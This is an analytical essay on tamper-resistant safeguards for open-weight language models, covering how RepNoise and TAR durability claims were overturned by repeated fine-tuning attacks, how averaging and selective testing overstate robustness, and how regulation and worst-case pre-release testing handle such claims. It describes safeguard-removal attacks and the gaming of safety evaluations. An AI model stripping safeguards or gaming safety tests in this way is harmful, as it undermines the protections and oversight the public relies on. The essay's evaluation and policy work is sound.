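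A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent, which is what guessing would achieve, and that two attacks raise it to 60 percent. The average is:

*(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) ÷ 28 = 27.5*

An attacker who uses either of the two successful methods gets a model that scores 60 percent, but a reader who sees the 27.5 percent figure would reasonably conclude that the model still knows almost nothing.

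More generally, if *k* out of *n* attacks reach 60 percent and the rest stay at 25, the average is 25 + 35 × *k*/*n*. Adding attacks that fail therefore lowers the average, even if authors add them only to be thorough, but no added attack can lower the worst-case result.

| How the results are combined | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 attacks count equally | 27.5% | 60% |
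| 28 more failed attacks are added | 26.3% | 60% |
| The two kinds of attack count equally | 42.5% | 60% |

The last row treats the 26 failed attacks as one kind and the two successful ones as another, following a suggestion by Qi and colleagues that averages should account for attacks that are close copies of each other. They mainly recommend emphasising the worst case.

The worst case is also biased, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a little too high. The biology test has 1,273 four-option questions, and a model that took it 28 times, guessing at random, would typically have a best score of about 27.4 percent. A score near 27.5 percent could therefore be the worst case for a model that guesses at random or the average for a model that two attacks have broken, so readers need to know whether it is a worst case or an average.

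In the first version of the TAR paper, the model's average biology score after attack was 31.3 percent. Even if both low-rank attacks had restored the undefended model's full 70.5 percent, the other 26 attacks would have averaged about 28.3 percent, so some of them must have recovered a little knowledge too. The paper also showed the result of every attack in a separate chart, so a careful reader could find the failures.

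Someone trying to remove a safeguard will use whichever method works, rather than pick one at random from those tested, so an average across methods is the wrong summary of how well the safeguard resists attack. Something like an average may be useful for ordinary users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, provided the mix of tests resembles what those users do.

### From "resistant" to "tamper-proof"

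Some words, such as "unlearned", imply more than the experiments measured. Rando and colleagues explain that machine unlearning originally had a precise meaning: removing the influence of particular training data so completely that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Exact methods for doing this exist for some simple models. Researchers later used the same word for removing a whole topic, such as dangerous biology, where nobody can say exactly which data are involved or what the finished model should look like.

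When researchers report that a model has "unlearned" a subject, they have observed a low score on a particular test, but readers may well assume the knowledge has been deleted. Qi and colleagues point out that a model might lose the ability to produce the right answer letter in a multiple-choice exam and still explain the answer in prose. They advise authors not to claim unlearning until they have retested the model with differently formatted questions and after fine-tuning it on unrelated data, checks that RepNoise and the first TAR model would not have passed.

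A paper's title can also claim more than its results support. Qi and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues cite the RepNoise paper as "Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs", although the paper warned against treating the method as a comprehensive defence. The paper later appeared under a more neutral title.

Descriptions of TAR made stronger claims the further they were from the experiments. The body of the first paper reported the low-rank failures, and an appendix added that tamper resistance should only supplement other measures, but the abstract mentioned neither point.

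In a short talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in October 2024, Mantas Mazeika presented the work for Tamirisa and colleagues. "This method actually works," Mazeika said, calling the result "crazy and surprising". Mazeika mentioned the loss of general ability and the extensive testing, but not the attacks that had succeeded. That was a serious omission, even though a talk of a few minutes can't cover every exception.

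PromptLayer, a software company, titled its summary of the paper *Can We Make Open-Source LLMs Tamper-Proof?* (2024). The paper had claimed resistance, but "tamper-proof" suggests that nobody can remove the safeguard. The overstatement is mild because the headline is a question. The summary also shows how an old claim can stay in circulation. Its last listed update was on 14 September 2024, the day Tamirisa and colleagues posted the third version of their paper. They posted a fourth in February 2025, after the re-test had exposed the variation between runs.

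No press release or policy brief seems to have repeated TAR's claim without its limits. There is therefore evidence that caveats were lost between the paper and the headline, but no evidence that the headline then affected an official's decision.

Figures can also be inconsistent within a single paper. In the first TAR paper's refusal experiment, the table gives a success rate after attack of 63.9 percent for TAR and 72.5 percent for ordinary refusal training, a gap of 8.6 points. The text gives 61.7 percent for TAR and more than 77 percent for ordinary refusal training and two other methods, a gap of at least 15 points. Most likely, somebody updated the table but not the text. The mistake favoured the new method, and a summary written from the text alone would have repeated it.

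### Developers and the choice of test

A company that wants to release a model's weights benefits when its safeguard passes a test, whether or not the safeguard would stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, the company may game the evaluation with a superficial safeguard. Researchers measure the size of an attack by steps, words of training text, computing power or effort, and no toolkit covers the full range of tampering, so developers have wide discretion over how they test their safeguards.

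A fragile safeguard is much more likely to appear durable if its developer can choose which test result to report. Suppose the safeguard has a 25 percent chance of passing any one test, and the outcomes are independent. A developer that can try six tests and report only the best result will have a pass to report about 82 percent of the time (1 − 0.75^6), compared with 25 percent if everyone has to use the same test. Real tests resemble each other, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, but it would not disappear.

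Developers can game a test without meaning to. A team that adjusts its model until its score on a multiple-choice exam falls may believe it has removed the knowledge when the model has only stopped picking the right letter. Automated judges can mislead developers in a similar way. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that filters answers using a program much like the judge that grades them can get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Such filters are separate from the model's weights, but the same thing could happen if a developer used a program to train a model's refusals and later used it to score them.

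A common test would remove developers' choice of test, but it would give them a fixed target to train against. The test would stay useful longer if outsiders ran it and changed the attacks regularly.

For now, gaming is mostly a prediction, because developers have reported so few tampering tests that there are hardly any results to game.

### Relief from an unwelcome choice

Restricting open weights would deprive researchers and small companies of useful models, but allowing them means regulators must accept some misuse. A safeguard that nobody could remove would make the choice much easier. Tamirisa and colleagues made this case for their own research, writing that progress would give regulators and developers a valuable tool for easing the dilemma. Qi and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a sign that policymakers had begun to see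 durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks.

This hope may make officials less critical of the evidence, though this is an inference. Someone who needs a solution has less reason to ask how many times the researchers repeated the attack, and may lack the expertise to judge the answer.

Supporters of open release also have a reason to welcome good news about tamper resistance. Qi and colleagues argue that if models become more dangerous and nobody finds meaningful safeguards for them, governments may heavily regulate or even ban open weights, and that this would be a loss for research and the public. But a safeguard that appears to work could become a condition of release, and small developers might struggle to afford it. Supporters therefore have a reason to be wary of such news too, which weakens their incentive to exaggerate it.

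Liability gives developers another motive to overstate durability. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have regulated developers of the most powerful models. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin explains that the amended bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The quality of a developer's safety protocol and its investigation of risks would have helped determine whether it had met that standard. The bill was vetoed, according to a later Center for AI Safety newsletter.

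Tamirisa and colleagues brought up the same standard two weeks before those amendments. They argued that a developer could be liable under existing law if criminals could easily adapt its model to cause serious harm. The developer could then use a published safeguard as evidence of care, whether or not the safeguard stopped anyone.

Six of the paper's fifteen authors listed the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation, as an affiliation. This overlap does not show that the bill influenced the paper's claims, and people who want firm rules for dangerous models would arguably rather hear that safeguards fail.

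### The critics' incentives and the case for modest claims

People who break defences also have an incentive to overstate their results, since a paper showing that a well-known method fails attracts attention. Rando and colleagues subtitled their paper "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", but in the text they allow that newer models may well be harder to attack on average and say that the worst case has barely improved. Zloczower and colleagues similarly overstated their result when they claimed that one attack broke every type of defence, a claim they later narrowed.

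Measurement can overstate the success of attacks as well as defences. Rando and colleagues observe that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. People without specialist knowledge are not much better, because they can't tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Some reported failures of refusal training may therefore have given attackers little useful information. This objection applies less to the biology results for TAR, because the exam had correct answers.

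Employers may have interests too. *Position* has four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic, and four of the ten researchers who re-tested RepNoise and TAR were affiliated with Google. Both companies sell access to closed models that compete with open ones, though Google also releases open weights. There is no sign that these ties affected the findings, and Qi and colleagues published their code so that others could check their results.

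A more practical concern is that few people do this work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote that re-test, *Position*, the 2025 study that broke twelve defences, and both of the large studies of failed classifier defences. Researchers who work together so often may overlook the same important attacks.

Defence researchers can also fairly reply that they acknowledge limits. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the TAR paper, also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, which reports that defences perform much worse when other people test them. Qi and colleagues credit both defence teams with early progress on a hard problem and accept that the teams' methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

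Incomplete progress is worth publishing. If journals and conferences accepted only defences that nobody could break, they would get very few honest papers, and authors would have more reason to hide failures. Rando and colleagues distinguish research on real security from research that advances scientific understanding, and ask authors to state which they are doing. For the second purpose, they favour narrow problems that researchers can define exactly and measure properly. Resistance to 500 steps of one kind of fine-tuning is such a problem, and a careful paper about it could help later researchers even if the result would be no use to a company deciding whether to release a model.

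Exaggerated claims about attacks can also do harm, for example by persuading developers that safeguards aren't worth adding or leading a regulator to block a useful model. But a developer that withholds a model because of a mistaken attack paper can still release the weights later.

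## How a fragile claim could satisfy a regulator

Suppose a large developer trains a safeguard against hazardous biology into a powerful model. In August 2026 its researchers publish a paper reporting that the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The developer cites the paper when it releases the weights in September. In December another group restores the hazardous knowledge by running the same attacks a few more times.

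This case is hypothetical, but the claim about TAR was also overturned four months after it was made. A good rule would have made the paper insufficient grounds for release in September, or at least required someone to act in December, but several existing rules do neither.

### Reasonable care under SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The bill also covered modified copies of a model, so a developer could not have avoided responsibility by saying that someone else had fine-tuned it.

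The August paper would have helped the developer in court. Courts judge care by what a developer knew or should have known at the time, so the December reversal would not by itself prove negligence. But a plaintiff could point out that similar defences had failed before, and could cite the checklist Qi and colleagues published in 2024, which advises testers to repeat attacks with different random seeds and report the worst result. A developer that had ignored this advice would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

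Showing that other developers were equally lax would not be a complete defense. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable because their tugs lacked radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a critical failure of controls on modifying a model, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A reversal arguably fits that description, so the developer might have had to report it in December.

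Ordinary negligence law still applies without the bill, but a negligence claim generally requires an injured person and proof that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If nobody has yet misused the model, the December paper does not give anyone grounds to sue.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two drafts of advice for developers. Qi and colleagues read the first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), as favouring durable safeguards. The clearest support for that reading is one line in an appendix of examples, which suggests training methods that "make it more difficult for subsequent fine-tuning to remove safeguards". The line cites a 2022 paper on self-destructing models, whose lead author, Peter Henderson, later co-wrote the re-test of RepNoise and TAR.

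The same appendix warns that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should rely on them only with evidence that they work. The main text explains what that evidence should look like, but parts of it are weaker in the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Both drafts recommend red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

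| Subject | Draft of July 2024 | Draft of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before relying on a safeguard | Establish "reliable evidence" that it works | Establish "evidence" that it works, for example by red-teaming |
| Who does the red-teaming | Outside experts, meaningfully independent of the developer | A capable team, with independence as one factor to consider |
| How long the results apply | The developer defines the period explicitly | No defined period, but the developer considers what attackers may learn |

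Under the first draft, the August paper would have fallen short because the developer's own researchers did the testing. A developer following the second draft could more easily argue that it had done enough, although that draft is more explicit about the underlying problem and describes safeguards as "often brittle". Both drafts advise developers to compare the testers' time and resources with a real attacker's, and to leave a larger margin of safety when a risk is severe or uncertain. Either draft would have given a careful developer good reasons to distrust the paper.

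The second draft gives some advice that applies to the situation in December. It counts weaknesses in safeguards as model flaws and recommends that developers publish a policy on how outsiders should report flaws and how the company will respond. It also recommends legal protection and rewards for researchers who find them. The draft suggests that developers who can no longer restrict access plan how misuse will inform later releases. It does not specifically advise a developer to withdraw a durability claim that has failed.

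None of this guidance is binding. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the status as "processing consultation" in late 2025. The developer in the test case could have ignored both drafts without breaking any law, though a plaintiff might use them as evidence of what careful developers do.

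### Required robustness in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its exemptions for open-source models do not remove these duties. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, a month before the release in the test case.

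The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and it gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. Signatories must also take account of how they release the model. This should raise the standard for open weights, because a company that releases them cannot monitor the people who fine-tune the model or cut them off, as it could if it offered fine-tuning through its own servers.

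The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because the chapter sets no attack budget and no level of harm that counts as failure. It expects developers to evaluate the safeguards on their own models using current methods, so a paper about a different, smaller model should not be enough. It also expects independent outside evaluation, except in cases such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But a developer could repeat the paper's 28 attacks on its own model, report a reassuring average and argue that this was sufficient. The outcome would then depend on whether staff at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, knew enough to object.

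The code is much clearer about the reversal in December. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The reversal would meet that condition if the case rested on the safeguard. The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights the order would come too late for copies people had already downloaded.

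### Disclosure in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, and sets no minimum standard for safeguards. The statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

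A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must disclose the results of the developer's risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any". The developer in the test case could therefore comply by summarising the August paper and stating that no outsider had tested the safeguard, which would at least tell readers that the evidence came from the developer alone.

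SB 53 could give NIST's advice more influence if NIST finished it. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, large developers must describe how they approach national standards and industry best practices. But a developer could do that without adopting any particular test.

The law would probably require no report in December. Mayer Brown (2025) lists critical safety incidents including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Unauthorised modification of weights also counts, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Researchers who break a safeguard in a laboratory have not harmed anyone, and their fine-tuning would probably not count as unauthorised if the model's licence permitted it.

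The developer would still have to review its general framework for managing risk. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that this review is annual and that the developer must update the framework if necessary. If the last review was in August, the next might come eight months after the reversal.

New York's RAISE Act will not apply until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared earlier versions of the two bills, contrasted New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if a reversal counts as an incident. The version that New York's legislature first passed counted critical failures of controls on modifying a model as incidents, much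 as SB 1047 had. Under the amended approach, a reversal that injured nobody would probably not count.

### When an overstated claim becomes a misleading statement

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. This may be the law's most useful provision for durability claims, because it applies even if nobody has been injured. A claim that nobody can restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons is plainly about managing catastrophic risk.

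The same legislative analysis describes an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the developer wrote and when. If it reported in September that the safeguard had withstood 26 of 28 listed attacks, and described the two failures, that statement remains true. If it wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard, the statement was false, but the developer could argue that it had trusted its researchers' results in good faith.

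It is harder to say whether that trust was reasonable. In August 2024 a developer could have argued that the field was new. By September 2026 anyone checking the literature would have found that small changes to the tests had overturned earlier claims. A developer that left out its own failed tests would have an even weaker defence, because it would have known facts that made the claim misleading.

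If the developer repeated the claim in January after reading the December paper, it could no longer plead good faith unless it had real grounds for disputing the new result. It is less clear whether leaving the old sentence on a model card counts as making the statement again. No court seems to have decided how the provision applies to a durability claim.

The legislature cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the damage to its reputation might matter more.

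One objection to the ban, raised in a comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, is that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk if any remark could count as misleading. This is a real danger for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less serious for risk assessments, whose results large developers must publish. The ban also gives developers a reason to replace "cannot be removed" with a narrower, more informative claim such as "withstood 500 steps of this attack".

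### Federal measures in 2026

The US government might have tested the model before its release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported in August that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release cybersecurity testing. Government testing would be a welcome check on a developer's own results, but a developer can decline it, and a cybersecurity test might not cover a safeguard against hazardous biology.

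The government has also shown that it can make a company shut down closed models quickly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. A similar order in December could not have disabled the weights in the test case, so rules for open models have to take effect mainly before release.

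### Who tests, and against what budget

The simplest improvement would be to require independent testing before relying on a safeguard. The wording in NIST's first draft is a good basis, because it calls for testers who are independent of the developer and have no incentive for the safeguard to pass. The developer should not be the only one choosing the testers, since it could favour a lenient team. A regulator could assign testers from an approved list, and the developer could pay through a common fund so that no tester's income depends on pleasing a particular client.

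A rule should also base the attack budget on what likely attackers could spend, instead of letting the defence's developers choose it. A regulator concerned about criminal groups might decide that such a group could spend $5,000 on an attack, and require testers to spend at least that much on each of several different attacks.

A budget set in money, unlike a limit on training steps, adjusts as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves in two years, $5,000 buys twice as many steps, so the test becomes harder to pass without anyone amending the rule. With a limit of 1,000 steps, attackers could exceed the limit for less money each year. The budget would still need occasional review, because better methods can make an attack cheaper even when computing prices stay the same.

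The test should use the exact weights that the developer plans to release, and the tester should publish the worst result as well as any average. Together, these conditions would probably have exposed the safeguard's weakness in the test case before September, because the successful attack only required repetition. They would not catch every fragile defence, because no test can include an attack that nobody has invented yet.

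### When evidence expires and who reports a reversal

An expiry date is less useful for open weights than for a product that a regulator can take out of service. If the August evidence had been valid for six months, the September release would have been lawful, and the copies would have stayed in circulation after the evidence expired in February. Before release, the developer should therefore have to explain why the safeguard would last as long as the model remained dangerous, or why the release would be acceptable if the safeguard failed sooner.

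Expiry is still useful for later decisions. It could stop the developer from using the August tests to justify a new model the following year, or from continuing to advertise them. A reversal should invalidate the evidence at once, even if the certificate has not expired.

The developer should have to report a reversal as soon as it learns of credible evidence. Outside researchers may work in another country and have no obligation to the regulator, but they need protection from lawsuits and a clear way to submit their results. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to add a mechanism for reporting misuse after deployment. Any such system needs a separate category for reversals, because a reversal is discovered before any known misuse.

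California's 15 days seems a better reporting deadline than New York's 72 hours. The developer needs time to repeat the attack, and a few extra days matter less when it can't recall the weights. The developer's report could name the kind of attack, its approximate cost and the models that use the same defence, without giving instructions.

A public register of durability claims and reversals would mainly help people who have not yet made an irreversible choice, such as another developer about to release a model with the same safeguard, or a company deciding whether to build a product on the September weights. Both could learn of the reversal in December instead of coming across the paper by chance.

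### Bans, fixed tests and small developers

Requiring proof of durability would amount to a ban on open release if the rule demanded a safeguard that nobody could ever remove, because enough fine-tuning can probably undo any safeguard. Lawmakers who want to prohibit certain open releases should do so explicitly, so that people can debate the prohibition, rather than set a technical condition that no developer can meet.

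TechFreedom (2024), a policy group, quotes a July 2024 US government report that found too little evidence to conclude definitively that restrictions on open weights were warranted. Open models have become much more capable since then, so the finding may no longer hold for the strongest ones, but it remains a good reason to avoid burdening every open model.

A better rule would require evidence of durability only from developers that rely on it. A developer could release a model without that evidence if it showed that the risks were acceptable even with the safeguard removed. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, urged NIST to separate widely open models from more controlled ones and to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. That approach would make weak models easy to release, but a developer with a dangerous model would have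 to show that its safeguard had survived a serious test.

Fixed tests create a different problem, because developers can train their models to pass them. A regulator could combine a public set of attacks, which makes results comparable, with a private set that testers change for each model. A much better score on the public set would suggest that the developer had tuned its safeguard to those attacks, and the regulator should then disregard that score. Private tests are harder for a developer to challenge, so testers would have to show the developer the attacks and results afterwards and allow an appeal before the model's release.

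The cost of independent testing is a fair concern, but it depends heavily on the model's size. At $20 a run, the 360 runs that TamperBench did on each model would cost $7,200 in computing. For a model a hundred times larger, the same tests might cost $720,000, but its developer would already have spent far more on training. These figures exclude the testers' salaries, which for a small model could well exceed the computing costs.

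It would be better to exempt models with limited capabilities than to exempt small companies through a revenue threshold like SB 53's, because a small company can also release a dangerous model. It would also be better to subsidise tests for small developers whose models are not exempt. CAISI has already assessed at least one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, so public testing could build on that work.

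## How developers can decide without counting on the safeguard

A developer can avoid depending on a fragile safeguard by assuming that someone will remove it. The developer removes the safeguard from its own model, trains the model to be as dangerous as possible, and decides whether it would still publish the weights. If it would, the decision does not depend on the safeguard being durable, and still holds if a claim of durability is later shown to be false.

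### Measuring the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models have often estimated misuse by reporting how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures the released version, whereas a determined attacker will make a different one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at FAR.AI, call the difference between the two the safety gap and published tools for estimating it. With *D* as a score for dangerous capability:

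*safety gap = D(safeguards removed) − D(safeguards intact)*

A small gap between a model's test scores with and without safeguards can mean that the safeguards do little or that the model has few dangerous abilities to begin with, so readers need both scores. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* urges all AI companies to publish both. For open-weight models, the score without safeguards matters far more, because the developer can't keep the safeguards in place.

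Besides removing refusals, an attacker can train the model to get better at harmful tasks, and testers need to be able to change the weights to measure this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data to be the two most important techniques for open-weight releases.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b before the company released the model in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

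The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make this version as capable as possible in biology and hacking, two of the areas where OpenAI tracks severe risks.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while working on a problem and gave it specialised data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They compared the resulting model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with them on four further tests.

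| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

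*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on the first test. The other figure for this gap is different, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the model, but the two models were about equal on either figure.

The comparison with o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But the results do not show how far below the threshold o3 was. OpenAI had already decided to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High, and SecureBio measured a smaller margin between gpt-oss and o3 than OpenAI did.

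Training gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions achieved little, and its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps together, every model failed unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, that practice at hacking did not fix.

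### How the results entered OpenAI's decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say the findings "contributed to our decision" to release the model. OpenAI assessed the overall level of risk in a wider process than the paper's, which also considered likely attackers and available safeguards. Because the company could do little after release, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added beyond existing models.

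The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little.

OpenAI later applied the same estimate to gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of the model, reasoning in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This argument is fair for a narrow adaptation, but it would not work for a successor trained to be much better at programming, because programming skill also helps with hacking.

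### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It is much larger than gpt-oss, with 975 billion weights, and accepts images and audio as well as text. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing: the company's own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities.

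The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages across text, images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models. The outside testers examined it before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

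In the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considered a finding of no new dangerous capability important but not enough, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The card gives no scores for these versions, so readers can't check the conclusion as they can for gpt-oss. It reports that the released model scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model withstands harmful requests. All nine models in the card's comparison scored at least 98 percent, and the score doesn't measure how the model behaves after tampering.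 The card advises developers not to rely on Inkling's refusals alone.

Thinking Machines is also interested in removing dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by selecting the training data or by intervening afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution", and does not include it among its stated reasons for releasing Inkling. This is the right way to treat a promising safeguard, because the company can keep working on it without asking anyone to trust it yet.

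### A release assessed without fine-tuning

Published tests of this kind are still uncommon. Z.AI described none in its model card for GLM-5.3, and Meta deliberately left fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight programming model.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model with three open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four models broke into any of the ten practice machines. On biology and chemistry, Code World Model scored at or below comparable models. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

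Meta said it assumed a malicious user who was not an expert in developing language models. But an expert who publishes a modified model makes it available to non-experts too. Meta also found that models sometimes gave only general advice on a hacking puzzle instead of attempting it, possibly because of their safety training. It acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning.

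Its conclusion may well be right anyway, because the model was weak at these tasks and fine-tuning for hacking had barely improved gpt-oss. The same method would be much less convincing for a model near a dangerous threshold, where the outcome could depend on whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

### How much credit a release would need

A developer whose stripped model looks too dangerous may still want to argue that the safeguard makes release acceptable. It should then work out how reliable the safeguard would have to be. Let *U* be the expected harm if the safeguard fails, *S* the expected harm if it holds, *M* the most harm the developer would accept and *p* the probability that the safeguard holds. Release is acceptable when *p·S + (1 − p)·U* is no more than *M*, which means:

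*p ≥ (U − M) ÷ (U − S)*

If *U* is 100, *S* is 10 and *M* is 40, the safeguard needs at least a 67 percent chance of holding. In the earlier invented example, a defence that passed both its authors' test and an independent one had a 58 percent chance, which would not be enough. If *U* is below *M*, the developer does not need to count on the safeguard. A worst-case test is meant to establish whether *U* is below *M*.

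### Evidence that could earn some credit

Qi and colleagues drew their advice from the ways in which tests of RepNoise and TAR had gone wrong. For someone preparing a durability claim, it comes down to these checks:

- Run every attack with several random seeds and report the worst result.
- Repeat the attacks with standard training software and with modest changes to their settings.
- Ask the test questions in more than one format.
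- Measure side effects on unrelated abilities and on other safeguards.
- State exactly which attackers the claim covers, and claim nothing about the rest.
- Avoid the word "unlearned" unless the knowledge also stays away after training on unrelated text.

These checks would catch many accidental errors, but a defence could pass all of them and still fail against an attacker who trains for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the later version of a survey of fifteen defences, therefore uses "cost curves", which plot harmfulness and capability against the amount of training. It puts each defended model and an undefended counterpart through the same attack.

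The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where Carlini and colleagues recommended checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not make the attack more successful. They argued that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If harmfulness is still rising when the test stops, the tester has learned only how far the attack got in that time. The capability curve shows whether the attacked model is still useful.

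A developer can convert the curves into a dollar cost. If an attack needs 50 steps to make the undefended model harmful and 1,000 steps to do the same to the defended one, the defence has multiplied the attacker's work by 20. But if 1,000 steps cost $20, it has only raised the price of an attack from $1 to $20.

Finally, people who did not develop the defence must attack it before release, with the weights, a full description of the method, and time to tailor an attack to it.

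### What happens to an invented claim

Suppose a developer writes, "We have unlearned hazardous biology from our model, and attackers cannot restore it, even with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning." Its researchers ran each of 20 attacks once, and the model's average exam score afterwards was 27 percent. This example and the results below are invented.

| Check | Result | What the developer can still claim |
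|---|---|---|
| Five seeds per attack | Some runs succeed by 2,000 steps, none by 500 | The safeguard lasts 500 steps |
| Standard software and other common kinds of fine-tuning | Low-rank fine-tuning succeeds after 100 steps | It lasts 500 steps if the attacker trains all the weights |
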